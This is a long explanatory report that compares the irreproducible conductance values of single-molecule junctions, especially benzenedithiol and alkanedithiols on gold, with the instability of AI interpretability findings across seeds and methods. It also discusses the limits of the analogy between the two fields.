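# Irreproducible molecular contacts and unstable AI interpretability findings: how far the comparison goes

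## What the two fields measure and what it means to repeat a result

Molecular electronics is the study of electric current through single molecules, with the long-term aim of building switches, diodes and other components out of them. Interpretability is the study of what information artificial neural networks hold at each stage and which internal steps lead from an input to an output. Researchers in both fields have had trouble repeating their results. Laboratories that measured the same molecule long disagreed about how well it conducts, and the usual explanation is that the atoms where the molecule meets the metal are arranged differently each time. Interpretability findings often change when a researcher alters something that should not matter, such as the number used to start a random-number generator. The practices that chemists and physicists developed to cope with this trouble may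 be worth borrowing if it has the same structure in both fields, but could mislead if it doesn't.

### Current through one molecule

*Single-molecule quantum-transport phenomena in break junctions* (Gehring, Thijssen and van der Zant, 2019) defines a single-molecule junction as a molecule with an electrode at either end. The electrodes are usually gold. The molecule is attached to them by anchor groups, small chemical groups that bind to metal. These are often thiols, which attach through a sulfur atom, and sometimes amines or pyridine rings. Experimenters apply a voltage, measure the current and divide current by voltage to get the conductance, the inverse of resistance. They usually give it as a fraction of the conductance quantum, G0 = 2e²/h, where e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant. G0 is about 77.5 microsiemens (a resistance of roughly 12,900 ohms), which is about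 the conductance of a gold contact one atom wide. Most molecules conduct much less, often by a factor of a thousand or more.

They conduct less because electrons have to tunnel. In a metal, electrons can have any of a continuous range of energies. In a molecule they can occupy only certain fixed levels, and in a typical measurement none of these levels lines up with the Fermi energy, the energy of the electrons that carry the current in the metal. Quantum mechanics still gives each electron a small probability of crossing the molecule, which would be impossible classically. This probability falls exponentially as the molecule gets longer, at a rate given by the decay constant, β. Tunnelling describes conduction well in molecules of about 1 to 3 nanometres. In longer ones, electrons tend to hop from site to site instead, and the conductance then depends on temperature.

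The contacts enter the same calculation as the molecule. The simplest model keeps only the level nearest the Fermi energy, at a distance ε₀ from it, and describes the two contacts by couplings Γ_L and Γ_R, energies that express how strongly the level mixes with the left and the right electrode. For small voltages and low temperatures, the current formula that Gehring and colleagues give reduces to

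G = G0 · 4Γ_LΓ_R / (ε₀² + (Γ_L + Γ_R)²)

When the level lies far from the Fermi energy, the denominator is close to ε₀², so halving the coupling at one end halves the conductance even though the molecule hasn't changed. The coupling varies with where the sulfur atom sits. It can bind to a lone gold atom protruding from the surface, at the edge of a step, or in the hollow between several atoms, and each position has its own coupling strength and conductance. The conductance is zero if either coupling is zero, so no experiment can measure the molecule without its contacts.

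Experimenters cannot attach wires to a chosen molecule, so they use break junctions, which make thousands of contacts and leave it to chance whether a molecule falls into place. Gorenskaia and Low (2024) describe the steps of the most common version in their review of the measurement methods. A machine drives the gold tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope into a gold surface, so that the two fuse, and then pulls it back. A filament of gold stretches between them and thins. As it loses atoms, its conductance drops in steps, at whole multiples of G0, until the last atomic contact snaps. The strained gold springs back and leaves a gap of around 5 ångströms (half a nanometre). The junction sits in a dilute solution of the molecule under study, and occasionally one molecule bridges the gap. While it does, the conductance stays near one value, which appears as a plateau on the curve of conductance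 against distance. When the gap becomes too wide for the molecule, the plateau ends and the signal decays into the instrument's noise. A related method, the mechanically controllable break junction, bends a thin metal wire until it snaps, which gives steadier junctions.

The machine repeats this several thousand times. The researchers then pool the readings and count how often each conductance occurs, which gives the conductance histogram. Values at which many curves lingered form peaks, and they take the position of the most prominent peak as the molecule's most probable conductance. Most of the single-molecule conductances in the literature are such peak positions, so a published number usually summarizes many junctions. Histograms reproduce well, according to Gorenskaia and Low, but the values of individual junctions typically scatter with a standard deviation of at least an order of magnitude.

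Some of the scatter comes from the binding positions already mentioned, and some from gold atoms that the molecule pulls out of the electrode, or from the molecule sliding between positions as the gap widens. For these reasons, the plateaus usually slope, step down or jump. An electrode can also bind to the wrong part of the molecule. In certain molecular wires that contain pyrimidine rings, one electrode sometimes binds to a ring in the middle of the chain rather than to the anchor at its end, so the same compound gives both short, high-conductance plateaus and long, low-conductance ones. In one set of five-unit chains with ring-shaped units along the backbone, the short plateaus lay near 10⁻³·⁵ G0 and the long ones between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ G0. A pooled histogram can also hide small groups of unusual junctions. Researchers increasingly sort the curves by machine learning, which has its own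 pitfalls, according to the same review.

Experimenters don't watch this happen directly, and it usually remains unclear how a particular junction forms and changes after the gold breaks. Gehring and colleagues add that researchers are still working out the exact contact geometries and how they affect the current. Contacts are a good explanation, but for any given junction, researchers mostly infer it from curves and calculations.

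The JCGM (2012), the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines definitional uncertainty as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that results from the finite amount of detail in the definition of the thing measured. "The conductance of this molecule" leaves the contacts unspecified, so even a perfect instrument would give a range of values.

### What interpretability researchers look at

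A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using fixed weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers an internal layer computes for a given input are its activations. At each layer, a language model produces one such list, often thousands of numbers long, for every word or word fragment of the text.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a large body of data. Chance affects at least the starting weights and the order of the data, and a single number, the seed, fixes both. Two training runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights, even when the two networks perform equally well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save at one point in a run.

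Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can readily observe and alter a network's internal states, unlike those of a brain. But there are very many of these states, and they seldom mean anything individually, because a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use methods to interpret the activations instead of reading them directly. Four kinds of method recur below.

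A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but a plain probe cannot show whether the network uses it.

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to a particular output. Researchers use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. The same technique can score the model's internal components.

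A circuit is a small set of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers take to be the mechanism for one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) work together to let the model pick up a pattern from its input.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into parts that people may be able to name. It approximates a list of activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary D, h ≈ Dz, where almost all entries of z are zero. In its standard form, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the directions features and try to work out from examples what each one responds to.

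Interpretability methods produce different kinds of findings. A probe yields an accuracy and a direction, an attribution method yields a ranking of words, circuit analysis yields a diagram, and an autoencoder yields a dictionary with thousands of entries. Conductance is a single number on one scale, so two laboratories can subtract their values to see how far apart they are. Research groups comparing circuits must first agree on what it would mean for circuits to be close.

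### Three ways to repeat a result

The standard words for repeating a result are of little help, and plain descriptions are safer, because each field defines the words differently. For the JCGM, repeatability concerns measurements made with the same procedure, operators, instrument and place over a short time, and reproducibility concerns measurements made in different places, by different people, with different instruments. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for getting them in studies that collect their own data. The ACM, the main learned society of computing, announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it had swapped its definitions of the two words to match other fields. It now calls a result "reproduced" when a different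 team obtains it with the same set-up, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with a different set-up. A chemist who has reproduced a conductance may thus have changed the place, the people and the instruments, while a computer scientist who has reproduced a result may only have run another team's program.

The least demanding way to repeat a measurement is with the same team and the same set-up. In *Reproducible measurement of single-molecule conductivity*, Cui, Primak and colleagues measured octanedithiol, a chain of eight carbon atoms with a thiol at each end. They bonded the molecules chemically to gold at both ends and found that the current–voltage curves were whole-number multiples of one basic curve, which let them identify the contacts that held a single molecule. They obtained a resistance of 900 ± 50 megohms, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ G0, from more than 1,000 molecules. This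 precise result shows that the procedure gives a consistent answer in one team's hands, but it doesn't rule out a systematic error in the procedure.

Repeating an interpretability analysis exactly reveals little, because the same code run with the same seed returns much the same numbers. The informative repeat changes only the seed of the analysis. Barez and colleagues report that a new seed can give a sparse autoencoder a substantially different dictionary, even when the model, the data and the autoencoder's design are fixed, and that often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur.

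A harder test is to repeat the work on the same kind of object with another team or another set-up. Before the octanedithiol work, measurements on molecules such as DNA gave conflicting results depending on the method, according to Scientific American's *Molecular Electronics Advances Two Steps Closer to Reality*. Stuart Lindsay, one of the physicists on the octanedithiol team, credited the gold bonds with removing much of the variability. Published values for benzenedithiol also conflict. But even in molecular electronics, a change of technique does not always change the result. Gorenskaia and Low cite evidence that three techniques give the same or a similar conductance for a given molecule: the break junction, a variant in which the tip approaches the surface without touching it, and another in which the tip stays still while molecules jump in and out of the gap.

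The corresponding case in interpretability is attribution. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Unlike chemists, interpretability researchers can run every method on an exact copy of one network and one input, so such a disagreement has to come from the methods. Either some of them are inaccurate or they measure different things under the same name.

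The last kind of repetition uses a new object of the same type. The JCGM's definitions don't distinguish it from the other kinds, since both cover measurements on "the same or similar objects". The nearest official term is probably the National Academies' "generalizability", the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. In molecular electronics the new object is a new device. Electrical break junctions, in which a rising voltage breaks a narrow wire and leaves a gap a few nanometres wide, need a freshly made device for every junction, and only about one attempt in ten yields a molecular junction. Gehring and colleagues say that studying large numbers of them is therefore slow, so statistics are much harder to obtain than with mechanical break junctions.

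In interpretability, repeating a result on a new object means testing it on a retrained model, with the same architecture and data but another seed, or more loosely on any separately trained model of a similar kind. Researchers disagree about whether findings carry over, and the answer seems to depend on the level of detail at which models are compared. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong one, that their internal representations also converge. Attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak claim. The strong claim has less evidence and relies on numerical similarity measures whose results recent studies found fragile.

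### The comparison and how to test it

Any analogy between two fields holds in some respects and fails in others, and it is easy to count only the matches. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse used a three-part division that guards against this. The positive analogy is the set of points known to match, the negative analogy is the set known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the set whose status is not yet known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces the three names to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and credits Hesse, in 1966, with a table that sets the two domains side by side. The neutral points are the ones worth working on, because research can settle them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched hydrogen well enough that physicists had reason to try it further, but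 failed for atoms with more than one electron, so that points that had been neutral turned out to be negative.

The mapping proposed here pairs the molecule with the model, the metal contact with the interpretability method, and the conductance with the finding. It was made for this report, and a search found no published work that compares the two problems. Here is the mapping in Hesse's layout.

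| Molecular junction | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Molecule | Model |
| Metal contact, with its particular arrangement of atoms | Method, with its particular settings and seed |
| Conductance | Finding |
| *Known:* a different contact arrangement gives a different conductance for the same molecule | *To be tested:* differences in the method explain why findings about the same kind of model disagree |

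Hesse called the relations across such a table horizontal and those within a column vertical. Horizontal pairings are easy to make, since anything can be paired with anything. The analogy depends mainly on the last row, where a causal relation that holds in the molecular column may or may not hold in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for when such an inference from one column to the other is valid. An analogy can at best make a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate.

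The right remedy depends on why interpretability findings are unstable. If the instability comes mostly from how the method is applied to the model, much as molecular results vary with the contact, then the molecular remedies look sensible. These are to fix the details of the method more tightly, repeat the analysis many times, and publish the distribution of results rather than a single run. If instead separately trained models differ internally, better methods will not make findings about them agree, and should not. A single unchanged model may also have several equally good explanations.

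The two fields differ in two ways that are clear before any testing. First, by the formula above, a junction has no conductance without its contacts, whereas a network computes its outputs whether or not anyone has attached a probe to it. Second, a chemist who makes a new device uses an identical molecule, but a researcher who retrains a model gets new weights, so the object of study has changed. Neither difference rules out the comparison, but both limit what a matching pattern of disagreement could prove.

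An analogy like this one can be reasonable and help researchers decide where to look, yet still suggest the wrong kind of explanation. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and for years searched the lines of light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum mechanics later provided an entirely different kind of explanation for the lines.

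## Benzenedithiol on gold: one molecule, many conductances

Contacts affect a molecule's conductance, but this does not prove that they are why laboratories disagreed. Benzenedithiol is the best test case because it was the first molecule whose conductance anyone tried to measure singly, and it has the longest record of conflicting values. The molecule (in full, 1,4-benzenedithiol) is a ring of six carbon atoms with a thiol at each of two opposite corners, and is about 0.85 nanometres long. Its published conductances range from about 5 × 10⁻⁵ G0 to nearly 1 G0, a spread of more than four orders of magnitude.

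The review *Advances and challenges in single-molecule electron transport* (2019) notes that benzenedithiol should conduct well, because it is short and its electrons spread over the whole ring, but that its measured conductance is extremely sensitive to how it connects to the gold. It adds that such a short molecule can fit into the gap in many ways.

### The published values

In 1997 Reed, Zhou and colleagues, in *Conductance of a Molecular Junction*, swept the voltage across benzenedithiol held between the two gold tips of a mechanically controllable break junction. At room temperature they found a gap of about 0.7 volts in which little current flowed, which they called "highly reproducible". They gave no histogram or other statistics, so readers could not judge how typical the current-voltage curves were. In 2008 Martin, Ding and colleagues, in *Lithographic mechanical break junctions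 for single-molecule measurements in vacuum*, found that in similar devices the current beyond the gap rose about ten times as steeply with voltage.

Xiao, Xu and Tao published the missing statistics in 2004, in a conductance histogram with a peak at 1.1 × 10⁻² G0. They included only curves with a distinct plateau, and according to the 2019 review, no other group has reproduced the histogram's shape.

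*Variability of conductance in molecular junctions* (Ulrich, Esrail and colleagues, 2006) measured several thiol-ended molecules at 293 K and 30 K. Individual traces had clear steps, but the conductances of these steps varied widely, and histograms of all the traces had no clear peaks at either temperature. A conference abstract of the work, *Gold point-contact measurements of molecular junctions* (Venkataraman, Klare and colleagues), adds that an automated filter improved the peaks only marginally, and concludes that differences in geometry from junction to junction dominate the measurement.

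The same review gives the next two values as 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ G0 for Lörtscher, Weber and Riel (2007) and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ G0 for Haiss and colleagues (2008), about 200 and 100 times lower than Xiao's 0.011 G0. Martin's group then built a histogram from 300 consecutive traces without discarding any. The readings covered the whole range below 1 G0, with small bumps above 0.1 G0 and near 10⁻³ G0 but nothing distinct at 0.011 G0. The histogram's shape also varied between the group's own experiments.

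### How selection and binning change a histogram

Experimenters have a good reason to select traces, since many pulls catch no molecule at all. But nobody has agreed on a rule for it. González, Wu and colleagues, in *Electrical Conductance of Molecular Junctions by a Robust Statistical Analysis*, list four practices from the literature. Some groups drop every curve without a clear plateau, others keep only the readings that lie on plateaus, or one average per plateau, or the sizes of the jumps between plateaus. Somebody has to decide how flat a plateau must be and where it ends, and an experimenter who already expects a certain value may decide accordingly. (Interpretability has its own version of this problem, to which a later section returns.)

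To see how much selection matters, González's group analysed the same octanedithiol data in three ways: with every trace, with only the traces that had plateaus, and with only the plateau readings. About half the traces had no plateau. All three histograms had peaks at multiples of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ G0, so selection removed background without changing the measured conductance. Octanedithiol may be an easier case, though. Laboratories' values for it also varied, but only from 1 to 25 × 10⁻⁵ G0, a much narrower range than benzenedithiol's. Ulrich's automated filter should have uncovered any sharp benzenedithiol peak hidden by empty traces. It hardly helped, which suggests that the plateaus themselves were scattered.

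Benzenedithiol can show conductance peaks even when nobody has selected the traces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Electrical and SERS detection of disulfide-mediated dimerization in single-molecule benzene-1,4-dithiol junctions*, kept all of their roughly 5,000 traces and got two pronounced peaks, at 10⁻¹·³² and 10⁻³·⁶⁸ G0 (about 0.048 and 0.0002). Martin's flat histogram is weaker evidence against such peaks than it looks. Junctions exposed only to clean solvent also gave readings all over the range, which the group attributed partly to pulling the contacts apart more than a hundred times more slowly than is usual with a scanning tunnelling microscope. A slow pull takes many readings of the empty gap, which can hide a real peak.

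Bin width also matters. Early histograms used bins of equal width in conductance, for instance 4 × 10⁻⁶ G0. At that width there are about 22 bins between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ G0, and 22,500 between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ G0. The same number of readings therefore makes a tall peak in the lower range but is almost invisible in the upper one. Logarithmic bins avoid this by dividing each power of ten into the same number of bins.

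Logarithmic histograms also make the background easier to remove. The conductance G of an empty gap of width d falls as exp(−2κd), where κ depends on the energy barrier between the electrodes. Because the machine widens the gap at a steady speed, it spends equal time on equal steps in the logarithm of G. An empty gap therefore adds a constant background to a logarithmic histogram, whereas in a linear histogram the background is proportional to 1/G and rises steeply at low conductance.

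Changing the bins can move the peak. Switching from logarithmic to linear bins in effect divides the histogram's height at each conductance G by G, which favours low values. If the logarithms of the conductances follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (in natural-log units), the linear peak is lower by a factor of exp(σ²). For a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the factor is about 3.8. Leary, Zotti and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Oligomeric Gold-Thiolate Units in Single Molecule Junctions*, report a shift of roughly this size for benzenedithiol. One group of plateaus peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ G0 in logarithmic bins and at 1 × 10⁻⁴ G0 in linear ones. Two laboratories with identical data could therefore publish values that differ by a factor of three. Xiao's and Haiss's values differ by a factor of a hundred, so binning cannot be the main cause.

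### How the contacts enter the current

The one-level formula from the first section can also be written as a transmission T(E), the probability that an electron arriving with energy E gets across the molecule:

T(E) = Γ_LΓ_R / [(E − ε)² + (Γ_L + Γ_R)²/4]

Here ε is the energy of the level, and Γ_L and Γ_R are its couplings to the two electrodes, each twice as large as in the earlier convention. At small voltages the conductance is G0 times T(E_F), the transmission at the Fermi energy.

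If the level lies 1 electronvolt (eV) from the Fermi energy and both couplings are 0.1 eV, then T = 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, which happens to be close to Xiao's value. Halving both couplings reduces T about fourfold, to 0.0025. A hundredfold reduction, enough to reach Haiss's value, requires both couplings to shrink to about a tenth of their original values. With the original couplings, moving the level to 0.5 eV from the Fermi energy raises T to about 0.038.

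A single low reading therefore can't show whether the coupling weakened or the level moved away. A full current–voltage curve is more informative, because the width of the gap depends mostly on the distance to the level, while the size of the current also depends on the couplings. Martin's group used a measuring scheme similar to Lörtscher's and found the same average gap, about 0.9 volts, but more than ten times the current. They took this to mean that the levels aligned similarly in the two laboratories but that their own junctions were more strongly coupled. This is the pattern to expect if the contacts caused the difference in current, at least for this pair of experiments.

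### Does the binding site explain the spread?

In *Understanding the Conductance Dispersion of Single-Molecule Junctions*, Li, Mejía and colleagues (2021) dispute that uncontrolled contacts cause the spread. Contacts can explain the spread for benzenedithiol only if its conductance varies with geometry by a large enough factor.

Calculations have disagreed about how much the binding geometry changes the conductance. Some found a change of only a few per cent, and later ones found orders of magnitude, according to *Advances and challenges in single-molecule electron transport*. Part of the reason may be that modellers tended to make the electrodes too regular. French, Iacovella and colleagues (2013), in *Structural Origins of Conductance Fluctuations in Gold-Thiolate Molecular Transport Junctions*, simulated benzenedithiol at 77 K between two flat gold surfaces, between two curved tips, and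 between a curved tip and a thin, badly deformed gold structure. They computed the conductance at 200 moments in each simulation, then repeated the runs with either the gold atoms or the molecule frozen.

Between flat surfaces, the conductance varied by less than a tenth of its average, and nearly all of that variation came from the molecule moving. With the two realistic tips, the variation was about as large as the average. In the most deformed junction, freezing the gold reduced the spread more than freezing the molecule did, so the gold's motion had become the main source. This supports the contact explanation, provided that "contact" includes gold atoms some way behind the bond. The variation is still far smaller than four powers of ten. French's group simulated only three junctions, whereas real experiments make thousands, but such thermal motion would widen a conductance peak rather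 than shift it a hundredfold.

Kaneko, Montes and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the molecular adsorption site of a single molecule junction*, tried to find out where the sulfur sat on the gold. They let the thermal motion of the atoms break a thin gold contact, then recorded current–voltage curves and Raman spectra of whatever was in the gap. A Raman spectrum uses scattered light to measure a molecule's vibrational frequencies, which shift slightly depending on how the molecule binds. Benzenedithiol had three preferred conductances: 2.4 × 10⁻², 3.4 × 10⁻³ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ G0. By comparison with calculations, the group assigned these to sulfur bridging two gold atoms, in the hollow between three, and on top of one, respectively.

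Fits to the current–voltage curves gave couplings of 0.12 eV for the bridge state, 0.06 eV for the hollow state and 0.01 eV for the top state. If the level stays fixed and lies far from the Fermi energy, conductance should be proportional to the square of the coupling. It should then fall fourfold from bridge to hollow and a hundredfold or a little more from bridge to top. The measured falls were sevenfold and about sixtyfold, so the coupling gives roughly the right size of effect. This agreement is a weak test, because the couplings and conductances come from the same electrical data. The Raman spectra provide independent evidence. One vibration of the ring appeared at 1567 cm⁻¹ in the high-conductance state and 1560 cm⁻¹ in the middle one, where calculations had predicted 1572 and 1561.

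The low state gave no Raman signal, so its assignment to the top site is based only on electrical measurements and theory. The theory is also least accurate for this state. The calculated top-site conductance is about five times too high, and the calculated bridge and top conductances differ by a factor of 14, compared with a measured factor of 60.

Other groups have assigned different conductances to the same sites. Kaneko's group collects the assignments made by the groups of Tsutsui, Kim, Karimi, Komoto and Leary. All values are in G0.

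| Group | Top | Hollow | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsutsui and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.1 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.0006 | 0.5 | – |
| Karimi and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.025 | – |
| Komoto and colleagues | 0.00031 | 0.0017 | 0.037 |
| Leary and colleagues | 0.02 | – | – |
| Kaneko and colleagues | 0.00039 | 0.0034 | 0.024 |

Reported conductances for the top site alone range from 0.00031 to 0.2 G0, a factor of more than 600. Karimi's group assigned a higher conductance to the top site than to the hollow site, while Tsutsui's and Kim's groups concluded the opposite. Kaneko's assignments agree well with Komoto's, but the two papers share four authors, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

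Experiments on another molecule, 4,4'-bipyridine, show more clearly that geometry can change conductance. This molecule binds to gold through a nitrogen atom at each end. When the electrodes are close together, its rings also couple to the gold, and the conductance is higher than when only the nitrogen atoms do. Mezei (2025), in *Characterization of conductance fluctuations in atomic and molecular junctions*, describes how an earlier group switched such junctions between the two states by adjusting the distance between the electrodes. Changing the geometry and observing the effect on conductance gives better evidence than matching a histogram to a calculation afterwards. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the whole range of benzenedithiol conductances.

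### What else could be in the gap

Alternatively, the low values may come from something other than a single benzenedithiol molecule between two pieces of gold. Leary's group and Zheng's group both concluded this in 2018, but they attributed the values to different sources.

Leary's group studied four thiol-ended molecules and a fifth with the same backbone as one of them but with methyl sulfide ends, which bind to gold more weakly. Every thiol gave at least two groups of conductance plateaus. The methyl sulfide gave one, which resembled the higher-conductance group of the thiol with the same backbone. The lower plateaus generally came after a higher one in the same pull and lasted 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres longer, about enough for one or two extra atoms in the chain. The team proposed that the molecule pulls out a unit of gold and sulfur from a neighbouring molecule, a structure already known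 from the surface of gold nanoparticles. For benzenedithiol, adding such a unit lowered the calculated conductance from 6.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ G0. On this reading, a true single-molecule junction of benzenedithiol has a fairly narrow conductance distribution, centred on 0.02 G0 and covering about 0.008 to 0.05 G0, a range that includes Xiao's disputed peak.

Zheng's group attributed the low conductance to pairs of benzenedithiol molecules joined end to end by a disulfide, a bond between two sulfur atoms. More than 95 per cent of their traces had a high plateau and then a low one. After allowing for the gold springing back, the low plateaus ended at about 1.22 nanometres, which is too long for one molecule and close to the 1.32 nanometres calculated for a pair. When the group added a reagent that breaks disulfide bonds, the low peak nearly vanished and the high one stayed.

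That last experiment is the most direct test in the dispute, because removing the suspected cause also removed the effect. Yet Leary's data fit badly with disulfides. One of the other thiols was a chain of three benzene rings, so joining two of these molecules would add three rings to the path, while joining two benzenedithiols would add only one. Leary's group found that conductance fell by a factor of about 5.5 per ring, so disulfides should have made the drop from high to low conductance some 30 times larger for the longer molecule. The drops were nearly the same, about 65-fold for benzenedithiol and 50-fold for the chain. Zheng's group ruled out molecules stacked face to face but did not test gold–sulfur units. Both explanations could be right, in different solutions. Gorenskaia and Low list reactions between molecules among the many events that can change a trace.

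If either group is right, some of the old disagreement arose because laboratories were measuring junctions with different contents. Haiss's value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ G0 almost coincides with Leary's lower conductance group in linear bins. A laboratory reporting that value and one reporting 0.01 G0 could both have measured correctly, and a better histogram would not have reconciled their results.

Even a single molecule in the gap can bind in different chemical forms. A thiol may keep its hydrogen atom when it binds, or lose it and become a thiolate. The computational study *Can molecular projected density of states (PDOS) be systematically used* models both forms, since experiments and theory indicate that benzenedithiol can be stable on gold in several structures.

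Differences in solvent and voltage fit within the contact explanation, because they may lead laboratories to sample different contacts. Martin's group worked in vacuum and suspected that some molecules lay flat on the gold because there was no solvent to stabilise them. They also found that amine anchors didn't narrow the spread of conductances in vacuum, although they had for another group working in solution. Kaneko's group found that the most common binding site for benzenedithiol changed from bridge to hollow as the voltage rose from 0 to 0.2 volts. Martin's histograms used 0.05 volts and Leary's benzenedithiol values used 0.2 volts, so the two may have recorded different mixtures of sites even before anyone selected traces or chose histogram bins.

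By 2019 the reported conductances had drawn closer. Leary's, Zheng's and Kaneko's groups put the high state at 0.02, 0.048 and 0.024 G0, and the low state at 3.0, 2.1 and 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ G0. For each state, the three values lie within a factor of 2.5 of each other, though Kaneko's group also reports a state in between. The groups still disagree about what causes the low state. Their proposals are a gold–sulfur unit, a disulfide pair and a sulfur atom on top of a single gold atom.

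Raman spectroscopy is the closest substitute here for seeing the atoms, but it has not settled the matter. Zheng's group recorded the vibration of a disulfide bond at 485 cm⁻¹ in both the high and low states, so its presence doesn't single out the low state. Kaneko's group looked for the same line and didn't find it. They attributed this to their dilute solution, but at 1 millimole per litre it was fifty times more concentrated than Zheng's. They had also deposited the molecules beforehand, which may matter more. Zheng's group published a Raman spectrum of the low state, whereas Kaneko's detected no signal from it.

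## Alkanedithiols and OPE3: what laboratories agree on

Published conductances for benzenedithiol span a factor of 10,000, an unusually wide spread. For other molecules, laboratories agree about some quantities and disagree about others. The clearest example is the alkanedithiols, which are chains of CH2 units (a carbon atom with two hydrogens) with a thiol group at each end. Octanedithiol, for instance, has eight units. According to *Advances and challenges in single-molecule electron transport*, reported conductances for a chain of a given length differ by nearly a factor of 100, but most laboratories find that conductance falls at about the same rate as the chain gets longer.

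### The length law

An alkane chain contains only single bonds, so it has no electrons that spread along it as they do around a benzene ring, and electrons from the gold have to tunnel across its whole length. Each added unit reduces their chance of crossing by the same factor. For a chain of N units this gives

G = Gc · exp(−βN)

where β is the decay constant and Gc is the conductance that the formula gives at N = 0, with two contacts and no chain between them. The contact resistance is 1/Gc. Researchers get it by extrapolation: they plot the logarithm of G against N, fit a straight line with slope −β, and extend the line back to zero length.

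In this formula, worse contacts lower the line without changing its slope. Suppose two laboratories both have β = 0.9, but one has Gc = 0.1 G0 and the other 0.001 G0, which correspond to contact resistances of about 130 kilohms and 13 megohms. They measure 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ G0 for six units, and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ G0 for eight. Their values for each molecule differ a hundredfold, yet both find that the shorter molecule conducts about six times better, because Gc cancels in the ratio and leaves exp(2β) = exp(1.8) ≈ 6.

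Nearly all the published alkanedithiol data fit β = 0.9 ± 0.2 per CH2 unit. This agreement is real but looser than it looks, because β is an exponent. The conductance ratio between a six-unit chain and an eight-unit chain is 4 if β = 0.7 and 9 if β = 1.1, so laboratories could still differ by a factor of about two on this ratio. For chains that differ by eight units, the same range of β allows a difference of a factor of about 25.

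For long enough chains, theory predicts that β depends on the molecule and on where the Fermi energy lies relative to its levels, but not on the anchor groups. Experiments with other anchors support this. In *Single-Molecule Circuits with Well-Defined Molecular Conductance*, Venkataraman, Klare and colleagues measured alkane chains of two to eight units with amine anchors instead of thiols. They found β = 0.91 ± 0.03, about the same as with thiols, but a contact resistance of about 430 kilohms, roughly ten times the value that others had obtained for alkanethiols with a conducting atomic force microscope. The anchors may not be the whole reason for this difference, because that microscope presses on the molecules.

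β changes with the backbone. Under similar conditions, it was 0.75 per unit for chains of silicon atoms and 0.94 for alkanes. So insensitivity to everything doesn't explain why β is stable.

### Three conductances for one chain

Laboratories did not always agree on β. After the octanedithiol measurement described in the first section, Cui's group measured longer chains and found β = 0.58 ± 0.06. Xu and Tao obtained 1.04 ± 0.05, with conductances more than ten times higher than Cui's. Haiss's group then repeated the measurements with other techniques and got results close to Cui's.

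Li, Pobelov and colleagues (2008), in *Charge Transport in Single Au|Alkanedithiol|Au Junctions*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They brought a gold tip close to a gold surface carrying the molecules, stopped before metal touched metal, waited a tenth of a second for molecules to attach, and pulled back. They repeated this thousands of times. The group built its histograms from only the 10 to 40 per cent of traces that had usable plateaus, but histograms of all the data points gave the same conductances.

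Each chain except the shortest had three series of peaks, which the group called low, medium and high. Within each series, the peaks were at whole multiples of a basic value, as expected for one, two or three molecules side by side. The basic values, converted here to units of 10⁻⁵ G0, were as follows.

| CH2 units | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 83 | – |
| 6 | 3.2 | 26 | 123 |
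| 8 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 27 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.2 |

The high values are mostly about five times the medium ones, but in both series molecules with six units conduct about 4.5 times better than those with eight. The fitted decay constants also agree, at 0.96 ± 0.15 for the high series and 0.94 ± 0.05 for the medium one. Individual steps fit the decay law less well. From eight to ten units, conductance falls tenfold in one series and twelvefold in the other, while the fits predict a nearly sevenfold drop.

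The low series doesn't follow the law. Its five-unit chain conducts slightly worse than its six-unit chain, and a forced straight-line fit gives a β of only about 0.45.

To explain the three series, Li and colleagues calculated the conductance of many possible junctions. A straight chain with each sulfur on top of a single gold atom matched the medium series. If each sulfur instead bridged two gold atoms, the calculated conductance rose fourfold, a factor of two per contact, because electrons had twice as many ways to leave the sulfur. The group assigned the high series to this arrangement. Kinking the chain by twisting it about one carbon–carbon bond lowered the conductance about tenfold. The group assigned the low series to a mixture of kinked chains with various contacts, which need not follow a single exponential.

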